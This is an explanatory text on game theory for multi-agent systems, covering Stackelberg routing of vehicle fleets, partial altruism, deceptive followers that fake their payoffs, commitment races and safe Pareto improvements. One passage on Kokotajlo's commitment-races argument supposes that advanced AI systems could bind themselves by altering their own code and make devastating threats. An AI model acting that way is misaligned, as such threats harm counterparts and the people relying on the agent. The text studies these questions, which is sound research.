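Suppose the company controls half the cars and sends them down the long road. The other half use the short road, where the trip now takes 1/2, and the average travel time falls to the optimal 3/4. With a quarter of the cars, the company can still lower the average to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 0.8125. The fleet's passengers get the slow trips, which raises a question of fairness, but their trips take no longer than they would if every driver were selfish.

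This kind of leadership, called Stackelberg routing, needs no payments or announcements. Swamy describes this simplicity as one of the method's advantages in *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games*. Drivers don't have to know or believe the fleet's policy, because they can respond to the traffic they meet.

A small fleet can greatly reduce the average travel time when congestion rises steeply with traffic. If the short road takes x¹⁰, where x is its share of traffic, and the long road always takes 1, sending 10% of traffic the long way cuts the average from 1 to 0.41. On other roads, a small fleet has no effect. If the short road takes x and the long road always takes 0.5, selfish drivers split evenly and every trip takes 0.5. When a small fleet moves cars to the long road, selfish drivers switch to the short one until both are equally fast again.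 The fleet can lower the average only if it controls more than half the traffic, because it can then put more cars on the long road than selfish drivers would.

### Filling the slowest roads first

With many roads, the company needs a rule for choosing where to send its cars. The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden proposed one called largest-latency-first, where latency means travel time. The company works out the best routing for all traffic and ranks the roads by travel time under that routing. It then fills each road to its optimal level, starting with the slowest, until it runs out of cars.

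The rule puts the fleet on roads that selfish drivers won't take. In the original two-road example, a company with half the traffic sends its whole fleet down the long road. If it instead split the fleet evenly, as the optimal routing splits all traffic, it would reduce the average travel time only to 0.8125, because the selfish drivers would all still take the short road.

Roughgarden proved that if the fleet has a share α of the traffic, this rule keeps total travel time to at most 1/α times the optimum on any number of parallel roads between the same two places. Swamy gives a short proof. Let OPT be the optimal total travel time, with all traffic counted as 1, and let L be the travel time on the fastest road in the fleet's plan under the optimal routing.

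1. Under the optimal routing, every road in the fleet's plan takes at least L. The traffic that the fleet replaces therefore accounts for at least αL of the total, so L is at most OPT/α.
2. The drivers' trips take at most L. If they took longer, the last road the fleet used and all the faster ones would be more crowded than in the optimum. The slower roads already carry at least their optimal traffic, so there would be more cars than exist.
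3. No road the fleet uses is slower than in the optimum. If drivers join one, it takes at most L, and if they don't, it carries no more than its optimal traffic. The fleet's own total is therefore at most OPT.
4. The drivers add at most (1 − α) × OPT/α, which brings the sum to OPT/α.

A fleet with a quarter of the traffic thus keeps total travel time to at most four times the optimum, which is useful mainly when selfish traffic could do far worse. When travel times rise more gently with congestion, Swamy proves a tighter bound of α + (1 − α)ρ, where ρ is the price of anarchy for that kind of travel time. With linear travel times, a fleet with half the traffic keeps the total within 17% of the optimum.

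Largest-latency-first doesn't always find the best policy. Roughgarden showed that finding the best policy is NP-hard even for parallel roads with linear travel times. Swamy credits Kumar and Marathe (2001, *Improved Results for Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies*) with a polynomial-time method that gets as close to the best policy as the designer likes on parallel roads. Swamy also reports Kaporis and Spirakis's result that a designer can efficiently compute the smallest fleet able to bring about the optimum. In the original two-road example, that fleet is half the traffic.

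### Why the guarantee fails in general networks

Real roads meet and branch. Swamy extended the guarantee, with a slightly weaker bound of 1/α + 1, to series-parallel networks, which are built from single roads by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side.

This guarantee doesn't extend to all networks. In *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (2010), Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer constructed networks with one origin and one destination in which the price of anarchy grows in proportion to the size of the network, whatever policy the leader uses. Even a leader that controls 90% of the traffic therefore can't guarantee an outcome within a fixed multiple of the optimum across all networks.

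They instead guarantee that an efficiently computable policy keeps total travel time no higher than the best routing would achieve with 1 + √(1 − α) times as much traffic. If the policy controls three quarters of the cars (α = 3/4), total travel time is no higher than it would be with 1.5 times as many cars under perfect coordination.

Swamy also proves that if a fleet never puts more cars on a road than the optimal routing would, the ratio of total travel time to the optimum is no higher than the price of anarchy for all-selfish traffic with the same kind of travel times. With linear travel times, the total is then at most 4/3 of the optimum. This bounds the worst case across all networks, but it doesn't rule out that a particular network does worse with the fleet than without it.

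### Three ways to run the same fleet

A company that wants to reduce everyone's travel time could run its cars in three ways:

- **Altruistic cars.** Each car picks the route that adds least to total travel time, given the traffic it finds.
- **A coordinated fleet.** A central controller picks all the fleet's routes to minimise total travel time, but takes the drivers' routes as given, just as they take the fleet's.
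- **A leader.** A central controller picks the fleet's routes after working out how drivers will respond, and sticks to them.

An altruistic car counts its own travel time and the delay it causes others. If a road takes time t(x) when x cars use it, one more car adds t(x) + x·t′(x) to total travel time, where t′(x) is the rate at which travel time rises with traffic. This is the road's marginal cost. If every car chose its route to minimize marginal cost, the routing would be optimal, so altruism looks like a safe goal to give a fleet.

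In the original two-road example, all three designs do equally well. The short road's marginal cost is 2x, so altruistic cars avoid it whenever x is above one half. A three-road network by Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, separates them. Half the traffic belongs to the fleet. Road A always takes 2, road B takes 2x, and road C always takes 1 but is closed to the fleet, perhaps because its cars aren't approved for it. Brown's numbers produce ties, which disappear if road A takes 1.99:

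| Design | Fleet's route | Drivers' route | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish cars | B | C | 1 |
| Altruistic cars | A | B | 1.495 |
| Coordinated fleet | A | B | 1.495 |
| Leader | B | C | 1 |

When half the traffic is on road B, the trip takes 1, but each extra car adds 2 to the total travel time of all cars. An altruistic car therefore chooses road A, where it adds only 1.99. A driver from road C then takes its place, so road B is as crowded as before. This continues until the whole fleet is on road A. The fleet's trips then take almost twice as long, and no other driver's trip is shorter.

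Central coordination doesn't help if the controller still takes the drivers' routes as given. With the drivers already on road B, moving fleet cars back there would slightly raise total travel time. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) proves that altruistic cars and a coordinated fleet reach the same equilibria whenever travel times are convex, meaning that each extra car adds at least as much delay as the one before. Under that condition, if the controller can't reduce total travel time by shifting a few cars, it can't do so by shifting many.

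The leader keeps its cars on road B because it expects selfish drivers to fill any space those cars leave. As in the purchasing game, a welfare goal alone isn't enough to produce a good outcome.

### Why the best leader never does harm

Without a fleet policy, selfish traffic would settle into some equilibrium. The leader can always send each of its cars along the route it would have taken in that equilibrium. If the remaining drivers also keep their routes, every road takes as long to travel as before, so none of them can gain by switching, and the traffic pattern is still an equilibrium.

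In this model, where each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, all the drivers' equilibria for a given fleet routing have the same travel time on every road. If the leader routes its fleet as selfish drivers would, total travel time is therefore the same as under fully selfish traffic, whichever equilibrium the other drivers reach. The leader can always choose this routing, so its best policy does at least as well as selfish traffic.

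The proof covers the best policy, which may be too hard to compute. A company can still protect itself by predicting the result of a rule such as largest-latency-first, comparing it with the selfish pattern, and using whichever is better. Swamy notes that designers can find the optimal routing efficiently under standard assumptions, and computing the selfish pattern is similar.

The leader needs good predictions of how much traffic there will be and how every road will respond to it, while an altruistic car needs only the current travel times and how quickly they rise. If the company's traffic model is wrong, copying may also fail to reproduce the selfish pattern.

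### How bad partial altruism can get

Brown works out the worst case for series-parallel networks. If travel times are polynomials of degree p and a share s of the traffic is selfish, adding the altruistic cars can multiply total travel time by at most

1 + p × min(s, 1 − s),

compared with all-selfish traffic. The three-road network, with ties broken the wrong way, shows that this limit is exact.

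The harm peaks when half the traffic is altruistic, at 1.5 with linear travel times and 3 with travel times of degree 4, which traffic engineers commonly use. The price of anarchy for all-selfish traffic is 1.33 and 2.15 respectively, so partial altruism is worse than complete selfishness in that worst-case sense. With linear travel times, this is true whenever the altruistic share is between one third and two thirds. A growing fleet could therefore do the most harm partway to full adoption.

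Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, identify when this can't happen. More altruistic cars never raise the total if three conditions hold:

- The network is series-parallel.
- Altruistic cars and selfish drivers may use the same routes.
- Those routes include every possible way through the network.

Brown's three-road network breaks the second condition because road C is closed to the fleet. The third condition is easy to overlook. In one example, two units of traffic make a trip with two stages. Each stage offers a choice between a road whose travel time equals the traffic x on it and a road that always takes 1. No one may take the fixed-time road in both stages, but a bypass covers the whole trip and always takes 3.

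If everyone is selfish, one unit of traffic takes a congestible road and then a fixed-time one, and the other does the reverse. Every trip takes 2, for a total of 4. If one unit becomes altruistic, it can move to the bypass to relieve the congestible roads, but the selfish unit then takes both of those roads and congests them again. Selfish trips still take 2, but altruistic trips take 3, so the total rises to 5, as in Hill and Brown's example. If the restriction is lifted, the altruists can take both fixed-time roads instead, and the total stays at 4.

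### Predicting the effect in a particular network

A company can't use worst-case bounds to predict what its fleet will do in a given city. Yi and Wei give conditions for a single network. They assume that both kinds of car may use every route and that travel times have the standard form of a fixed part plus a part that grows as a power of traffic. Under these assumptions, the total travel time is the same at every equilibrium.

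If all routes take equally long when empty, selfish traffic is already optimal and altruistic cars change nothing. The routes then rank in the same order by marginal cost as by travel time, so altruistic and selfish cars make the same choices.

**Improvement.** The total can't rise if no route has more human drivers than it would without the fleet. In that case, the altruistic cars have replaced some human drivers without pushing the rest onto other routes. This always holds in networks made of groups of parallel roads joined end to end.

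In Yi and Wei's analysis with linear travel times, the first few altruistic cars can increase total travel time. These cars move to a route that selfish drivers don't use, which lengthens their own trips but saves the selfish drivers some time once they have readjusted. The total rises if the altruistic cars lose more time than the selfish drivers save. The formal condition also requires that the altruistic cars have a single best unused route, that selfish drivers would strictly lose by taking any unused route, and that the routes in use not be combinations of one another.

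Their numerical example has six roads, including a direct one from start to finish. When the direct road takes 11 if empty, total travel time falls overall as the altruistic share grows. When it takes 18.3, the first altruistic cars raise the total. Without them, every trip takes 13.89. A car that moves to the direct road travels 4.41 longer, and if nobody else changed route, it would save the others at least 4.89 between them. But the other drivers switch among the remaining routes, which reduces the saving to 4.38, less than the time the car loses.

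The harm in this example is very small. The total peaks at less than 0.1% above its starting level, when the altruistic share is about 5%. Brown's much larger figure of 50% arises when half the traffic is altruistic and that half cannot use one of the three roads. Neither result shows how often real road networks meet the conditions for serious harm.

### When there are several equilibria

Copying works for the leader because the drivers' equilibria all have the same travel times. In games with both good and bad equilibria, the leader's task is instead to move everyone from a bad equilibrium to a good one.

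*Circumventing the Price of Anarchy* (Balcan, Blum and Mansour, 2013) gives the example of travellers sharing a van from the airport. Suppose 100 travellers can choose between two equally good vans, one costing 1 and the other 10, and everyone in a van splits its cost equally. If they all use the expensive van, each pays 0.10. A traveller who switched alone would pay the cheap van's full cost of 1, so nobody switches. If they all used the cheap van, each would pay 0.01. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the price of anarchy is 10. Balcan and colleagues note that reasonable people who knew the costs wouldn't end up in the expensive van, but that the good equilibrium is much harder to spot in larger networks.

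Altruism makes the expensive van even harder to leave. If one traveller switches alone, the group pays for both vans and its total cost rises from 10 to 11, so a traveller who cares about that total stays. Selfish travellers would leave the expensive van once it cost more than 100, but completely altruistic ones would stay at any price.

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, prove this more generally. If players give weight a to the social cost and 1 − a to their own, the worst-case price of anarchy in cost-sharing games with n players is n/(1 − a). In routing games with finitely many players and linear travel times, it rises from 2.5 when players are selfish to 3 when they are fully altruistic. Altruists reject changes that would hurt others, so more outcomes become stable, including bad ones. Good outcomes also become stable, and the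 paper's bounds on the best equilibrium improve with altruism. When each player picks one road from the same parallel set, even the worst equilibrium without randomisation improves as the share of altruists grows.

### A committed minority

A few travellers who commit to the cheap van can change what is best for the rest. If m of the n travellers commit, each of the others pays k/(n − m) when they all stay in the expensive van. One of them who switches alone pays 1/(m + 1), which is cheaper once m is greater than (n − k)/(k + 1).

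| Cost of the expensive van | Each traveller's share at the start | Committed travellers needed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 33 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The first switch lowers the cost per person of the cheap van and raises that of the expensive one, so all the other travellers follow. Travellers leave a worse starting point more easily because each has more to gain by switching. When the expensive van costs 50, a single AI agent that commits to the cheap van is enough to start the switching.

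The commitment can also be temporary. With k at 10, the nine who go first pay 0.11 each instead of 0.10 until the others join them. Everyone then pays 0.01, and nobody wants to switch back. In the two-road example, however, the company has to keep control of the cars on the long road for as long as it wants the benefit. Selfish traffic has no better equilibrium there, so the cars would return to the short road as soon as the company released them.

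### When good advice spreads

An authority may be able to recommend a good outcome without controlling who follows. Balcan, Blum and Mansour, in *Improved Equilibria via Public Service Advertising*, model such a campaign in four steps:

1. The authority recommends an action to each player.
2. Each player independently follows the advice with probability α.
3. The others settle into an equilibrium among themselves, given what the followers of the advice are doing. It may be the worst one available.
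4. The campaign wears off, and all players switch to better actions one at a time until nobody can gain by switching.

The number of followers the campaign needs depends on the game. In cost-sharing networks, any fixed share α of players following the advice helps. If the authority recommends the cheapest arrangement, the expected final cost is at most on the order of (log n)/α times the optimum, where n is the number of players. Without advice, it could be n times the optimum. Some players follow the advice on each recommended link and share its cost, so the others always have a reasonably cheap option. In some of these networks, even the best equilibrium costs about log n times the optimum, so the campaign's bound is worse than that by only about a factor of 1/α.

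In a consensus game, players choose red or blue and receive a penalty of 1 for each neighbour who chose the other colour. If everyone has many neighbours, the outcome depends sharply on whether more than half the players follow an authority's advice. Suppose one tightly knit group is all red, another is all blue, few links connect them, and the authority recommends red. If fewer than half the players follow the advice, most of a blue player's neighbours stay blue, so the remaining blue players don't switch. Those who did switch return to blue when the authority stops recommending red. If more than half follow the advice, most of each player's neighbours are red, and everyone ends up red.

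Advice can fail even when nearly everyone follows it. Balcan and colleagues describe n jobs and n machines, where each job runs almost instantly on its own machine and takes 1 unit of time on any other. A machine's total time is the sum of its jobs' times. Suppose the jobs start in pairs, each on the other's machine. Moving to its own machine would mean sharing it with a slow job, so no job moves alone. If all but two jobs follow the advice, those two can remain stuck on each other's machines, and the slowest machine still takes 1 unit instead of almost nothing.

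The designer can do better by choosing which players follow. In a consensus game where each player has few neighbours, a random group may miss whole neighbourhoods, so no share below 100% is reliably enough. But if every player has an odd number of neighbours, some group of at most half the players can always make the rest switch too by switching first. So when a company places AI agents among other participants, their positions can matter as much as their number.

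Balcan and colleagues (2013) drop the division between followers and everyone else. Each player repeatedly chooses between the advice and its own best response, and may gradually learn which works better. In cost-sharing networks with enough players for each pair of start and end points, this process also reaches a low-cost outcome with high probability. Players who respond only to the costs they observe can't be relied on to reach one in a reasonable time, because those costs don't show how much less an option would cost if others chose it too.

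## Counterparts that deceive, bargain hard or commit first

A single driver gains nothing by trying to influence a fleet's routing, but a supplier that deals with one large buyer can gain a lot, because the buyer's policy depends on what the buyer believes about the supplier. The supplier can mislead the buyer about its payoffs, hold out for most of the gains from the deal, or commit to a course of action before the buyer does.

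### Acting as if the payoffs were different

A leader that doesn't know the follower's payoffs can try different policies and watch the responses. In the purchasing game, a selfish buyer would vary p, the probability of paying for tooling, to find the lowest value at which the supplier makes custom parts. If the supplier responds honestly, that value is one half, and the supplier gets 0.5 per round.

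*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies followers who instead behave consistently like someone with other payoffs. The supplier has at least two profitable ways to do this:

- It makes standard parts in every test. The buyer concludes that tooling is useless and plays U, so both get 1. The total falls from 3 to 2.
- It makes custom parts only when p is at least 0.99. The buyer commits to 0.99, which gives the supplier 0.99 and the buyer 2.01. The total stays at 3.

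The first lie is simpler and pays the supplier slightly more, but it is the one that reduces welfare.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, by Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, proves that the follower can use such deception to induce any combination of leader policy and follower response that gives the leader at least its security level. This is the highest payoff the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does, so the follower can't push the leader any lower. To induce a combination that gives the leader more than this, the follower can threaten to answer every other policy with the response that is worst for the leader.

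A suspicious leader might notice that no real payoffs could produce such responses. Birmpas and colleagues therefore show that a consistent fake payoff table exists for every target that meets the condition, and that the follower can compute it in polynomial time. Their example, with one number filled in, shows how much is at stake:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 0.1 |

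If the leader plays Top with probability x, the follower gets 1 − x from Left and 0.1 from Right. The leader earns something only if the follower plays Left, so against an honest follower it sets x to 0.9 and gets 0.9, leaving the follower 0.1. If the follower acts as if Right were worth 0.99, the leader has to lower x to 0.01 to keep the follower playing Left, so the leader gets 0.01 and the follower 0.99. The payoffs sum to 1 in both cases, but the lower one falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

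According to earlier work described in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), the attacker's best lie in a security game is to act as if it wanted only to hurt the defender. The defender then gets only its security level, the payoff it could have guaranteed without learning anything about the attacker.

When a designer maximises the sum of payoffs, a follower that exaggerates its own payoffs also changes the leader's goal, because the sum includes them.

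### Defences against a deceptive follower

The theorem covers only the payoffs after learning ends, but lying also lowers the follower's payoff while it lasts. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* describes a method from 2022 that lets a patient leader get honest responses from a follower that discounts the future. One way is to wait before acting on the follower's responses. Suppose the buyer tests p = 0.7. Making standard parts there lowers the supplier's payoff by 0.4, and deception can later gain it at most 0.5 per round. With a discount factor of 0.9, those gains are worth at most 5 when they start. If the buyer waits 24 rounds before using the result, they are worth less than 0.4 at the time of the test, so the supplier does better to respond honestly.

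As another defence, the leader can publish in advance how its policy will depend on what the follower reports, and it can allow for lies when choosing this plan. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* proposed this for a follower whose payoff table comes from a limited list. Birmpas and colleagues expect the best plan to be very hard to compute if the follower can imitate any payoff table.

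*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) instead limits how much the follower can distort the leader's observations. For a repeated game with quadratic costs, it derives a lower bound on the regret of any learning rule and shows that a simple rule comes within a constant factor of that bound. It also gives an example in which manipulation helps the leader by partly correcting a bias in the leader's estimates.

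In the purchasing game, a designer who cares about the sum has a simpler option. D leads to custom parts for a wide range of supplier payoffs, so the buyer can commit to D without running tests. The supplier then can't change the policy by lying, because the policy doesn't depend on what the buyer learns.

### One deviant among welfare-maximising learners

The same trick works against a group of agents that all learn to maximise welfare. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) considers systems such as wind farms, where each turbine slows the wind for those behind it and nobody has an accurate model of the whole. The engineer gives every turbine a "completely uncoupled" learning rule, which uses only the turbine's own past actions and payoffs.

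They start from an existing rule that leads the group to the highest sum of payoffs in many games:

1. A content player repeats its usual action and very rarely tries another.
2. If its action or payoff changes, it usually becomes discontent.
3. A discontent player acts at random. After receiving a payoff u between 0 and 1, it becomes content with probability ε^(1−u), where ε is a small number.

Two discontent players both become content at once with probability ε^(2−S), where S is the sum of their payoffs. As ε shrinks, the outcome with the highest sum becomes far more likely than any other. This guarantee requires an interdependent game, in which every group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside it.

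Shah and Marden then let one player depart from the rule. If that player acts at random, the others never settle. A player that always repeats one action can also do harm, even if the action is the right one. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.5, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 0.8 while the cooperator gets 0. If one player always cooperates, the other gets 0.5 by cooperating and 0.8 by defecting, so it learns to defect. A designer therefore can't assume that steady cooperation will lead a counterpart to cooperate, even if the counterpart's learning rule was built to maximise welfare.

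A selfish deviant can do better by following the same rule but feeding it altered payoffs. Suppose it replaces 0.2 with 0.01, 0.5 with 0.02 and 0.8 with 0.9:

| Outcome | Deviant's payoff | Other's payoff | True sum | Sum with altered payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Only the deviant defects | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Only the other defects | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
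| Both defect | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.21 |

The pair now settles on the outcome where only the deviant defects, which raises the deviant's payoff from 0.5 to 0.8. The other player can't detect the change because it sees only its own payoffs. The argument doesn't depend on the details of the rule, so for every completely uncoupled rule that maximises welfare in all interdependent games, there is a game in which some player gains by switching to another rule.

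Shah and Marden also prove that no completely uncoupled rule can cope with a random or stubborn player in every interdependent game. These are worst-case results about long-run play, so a rule may still work well in a particular system. They also don't cover agents that can see what others do, such as a tit-for-tat player, which would notice a defection and respond to it. Shah and Marden suggest communication or coordination as possible remedies.

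### When both sides want to lead

The counterpart may also be able to make binding commitments. In the game of chicken from Littman and Stone's experiments, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, but the first to commit to defecting gets 3.5 and leaves the other with 1.5. If both commit to defecting before seeing the other's choice, each gets 1.

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo worries that advanced AI systems could get caught in commitment races. An agent that judges each choice only by its consequences gives in to commitments it already knows about, so others gain by committing before it does. This puts pressure on every agent to commit early, before it has thought carefully or learned much about the others. Who counts as committing first depends less on timing than on which agent takes the other's commitment into account.

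Even agents that want only to resist bullying could clash if they disagree about what is fair. Suppose two agents divide 10, but the second can use at most 5. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives each 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, gives the first 6.67 and the second 3.33. If the first has committed to refusing anything below 6.67 and the second anything below 5, they can't reach a deal, even though each thinks its demand is fair.

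Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might not avoid this race, because it rewards them for committing before they have thought it through. Devastating threats are rare among people, but Kokotajlo replies that an AI system can bind itself more easily, by altering its own code, and may have less reason to fear for its reputation. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious and doesn't estimate how often such races would occur.

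### Conditional and joint commitments

One answer is to make a commitment that depends on the other side's, as in a program equilibrium. If both players in chicken commit to cooperate only with a player that has adopted the same policy, each gets 3. A player that switched to always defecting would get 1, and one that switched to always cooperating would get 1.5.

If the other player has already locked in defection, an agent following this policy gets 1 instead of the 1.5 it would get by giving in. The policy also requires that each agent be able to read the other's commitment before it takes effect. Conditional commitments can support many outcomes, including lopsided ones, so the two sides may still disagree about which to choose.

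In *Computing Correlated Strategies to Commit to with Multiple Leaders*, Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti let the leaders commit jointly. A mediator recommends an action to each player, as in a correlated equilibrium, but the leaders bind themselves to comply. Any leader may leave the agreement before play starts, but it then becomes a follower and the mediator uses a different plan, which the players know in advance.

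In chicken, the joint plan can be mutual cooperation. If one player leaves, the remaining leader defects under the plan, and the player who left does best to cooperate, which lowers its payoff from 3 to 1.5. This works because a leader that leaves also gives up its power to commit. In a commitment race, however, a player can leave the negotiations and still bind itself.

Castiglioni and colleagues prove that there is always an agreement that no leader wants to leave. With three leaders, however, such an agreement may not exist if the backup plans must also be as good as possible for the leaders who remain. In their example, players 1 and 2 could each get a payoff of 2 by leaving first, but no joint plan gives both of them that much.

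### The option of not committing

Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, found a case where the ability to commit helps even if nobody uses it. In their model, two players can make commitments in rounds before the actual game. In each round, a player can rule out some of its actions for a small fee, give up the right to make more commitments for free, or wait. The game starts once nobody makes further commitments.

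One of their games is a stag hunt. If both players hunt stag, each gets 100, and if both hunt hare, each gets 80. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 20 and the hare hunter 90. Without commitments, both outcomes in which the players match are equilibria. Adding the commitment rounds removes the worse one:

1. The players don't both commit to hare at the same time. If one does, the other can save the fee by giving up its right to commit and simply hunting hare when the game starts.
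2. If only one commits to hare, it gets 80 minus the fee. It could have committed to stag, which would make stag the other's best response, and got 100 minus the fee.
3. If neither commits and both expect to hunt hare, either could make the same switch to stag and gain almost 20.

That leaves only outcomes in which both players hunt stag, and they can reach these without paying a fee. Dutta and Ishii prove this for pure coordination games, where the players rank all outcomes the same way, and for a wider class that includes the stag hunt. The proof assumes the players don't randomise in the commitment rounds.

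The free option to stop committing is essential in larger games. Dutta and Ishii show that in a game where each player has four actions, fees alone can leave the players with payoffs of 4 and 3 when 10 and 13 were available. Each player rules out its best action because it expects an even worse outcome if it waits. A player that can give up further commitments avoids this problem because it no longer has to make the commitment in the next round.

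The result doesn't solve the game of chicken. Dutta and Ishii's general theorems rule out both mutual defection and mutual cooperation in that game, so one player commits and gets 3.5 while the other gives in. The theory doesn't determine which player commits, and two players who each expect to win can still get 1 each.

### Making a fair offer the best response

The agent needs a rule for responding when the other side may already have committed to an unfair demand. Suppose two sides divide 10, the agent regards 5 each as fair, and both get nothing if it refuses. If the agent accepts every demand, the other side has a reason to demand nearly everything. Always refusing unfair demands removes that reason, but the agent then gets nothing whenever the other side makes one anyway.

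The agent can instead refuse unfair demands at random, just often enough that the demander does better on average by asking for a fair split. If the agent accepts a demand for 6 with probability 0.8, the demander expects 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, less than the 5 it would get by asking for half. The table extends this rule to larger demands, so that each extra unit demanded lowers the demander's expected amount by another 0.2.

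| Demand | Probability of accepting | Demander expects | Agent expects | Expected loss to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 4.8 | 3.20 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 4.6 | 1.97 | 3.43 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 4.4 | 1.10 | 4.50 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 4.2 | 0.47 | 5.33 |

When the agent faces a demand for 6, it expects 3.2, which is 0.8 less than it would get by always accepting. It therefore has to commit to the policy, and the demander has to know about the policy in advance. If the demander has already locked in a demand for 6 without knowing the policy, random refusal can't deter that demand, but it still saves 80% of the deal on average.

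The reasoning goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Its rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. In Yudkowsky's example, two agents play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose one agent offers to cooperate in only three rounds if the other cooperates in all four, which would give the agent making the offer 14 and the other 9. The other agent should refuse, because accepting would reward the demand.

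The other side may honestly have a different idea of what is fair. Suppose it thinks the first agent should get 11 and it should get 13. Yudkowsky suggests that they could settle on 10 for the first agent and 11 for the other side. Each side then gets less than the other thinks it deserves, so neither gains by exaggerating its idea of fairness, and both still get more than 8. Random refusal applies the same rule to the division of 10. If the demander sincerely believes it deserves 6, its expected share is 4.8 and the other side's is 3.2, instead of nothing for both.

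A commenter on the post proposed reducing waste by giving each side exactly what the other considers fair for it. The demander would get 5 and the agent 4, wasting only 1. Both do better than under random refusal, but the demander gets 5 whether it claims 5 or 6. Other commenters objected that this leaves it no reason not to exaggerate, and that even slight spite or carelessness could lead it to do so. A small penalty for claiming 6 discourages exaggeration but wastes more when the disagreement is sincere.

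Yudkowsky points out that the acceptance rate needed to deter an unfair demand also depends on the demander's alternatives. If the demander can get 2 elsewhere after a refusal, demanding 6 from an agent that accepts 80% of the time is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2, which is more than 5. To deter the demand, the agent would have to accept less than 75% of the time. The demander may also not know which kind of agent it is facing. Suppose a refusal leaves it with nothing. If more than one in six agents always accept a demand for 6 and the rest accept 80% of the time, demanding 6 from everyone is still worth more than 5.

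Yudkowsky's policy takes the fair division as given and can't supply one. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises the idea by giving each player its own set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. The designer still has to choose that set, and an agent with an inflated idea of fairness will waste a lot by following the policy.

### Making conflict less harmful

Another approach leaves the demands as they are and reduces the damage when they clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, study players who have representatives play a game for them. The representatives could be people or AI agents. The players trust their representatives' judgement but can't predict how they will play. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that is certain to leave every player at least as well off, however the representatives would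 have played under the original instructions.

The main example is the Demand Game. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil under it. Each country's representative decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. An army is always an advantage, so both raise one, and if both also demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

The countries can do better by forbidding their representatives to raise an army and telling them to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as the war. The payoffs in the table are made up, and Aliceland's are listed first.

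| Who demands the desert | Original game, with armies | New game, as the representatives value it | New game, as the countries value it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. Each country gains 6 if the representatives would have gone to war, and otherwise the outcome is unchanged. Nobody has to estimate how likely war was or agree on who deserves the desert.

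The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never choose a strictly dominated action, one that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play. The countries can therefore ignore the options without an army in the original game. The second is that the representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. A representative that demanded more because it knew the clash was harmless would violate the second assumption.

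Each country's instructions must also depend on the other's, because otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. Each tells its representative to play the new game only if the other country has given the matching instruction, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such instructions can form an equilibrium for any safe Pareto improvement, provided that each player would get at least as much from the original game as it could get if the others tried to minimise its payoff.

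A designer who controls only one agent can sometimes reach a good outcome without the other side's help. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource. The first can steal from it, and the second can prevent some of the damage with costly controls. By default, the first steals and the second uses the controls. If the first robot's owner commits it not to steal, the second no longer needs the controls.

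However, this could also change which project the robots choose, which might leave the second owner worse off. The first owner therefore also tells its robot to value the projects as if the theft and the controls were still in place. The robots' choice then stays the same, and both owners do at least as well whichever project it is. A selfish leader could try to gain more by committing its robot to its favourite project. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue for restraint because the other side may retaliate against a commitment that leaves it worse off, but has no such reason to resist a safe Pareto improvement.

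The idea grew out of surrogate goals, which Oesterheld proposed in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named in a 2017 blog post, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group. A surrogate goal makes an agent care as much about something harmless as about what others might threaten, so that they threaten the harmless thing instead.

Under the two assumptions, deciding whether a game has one of these improvements is NP-complete. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the players can create new options for their representatives with any payoffs possible in the original game. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify only afterwards, and gives efficient methods for some settings and hardness results for others.

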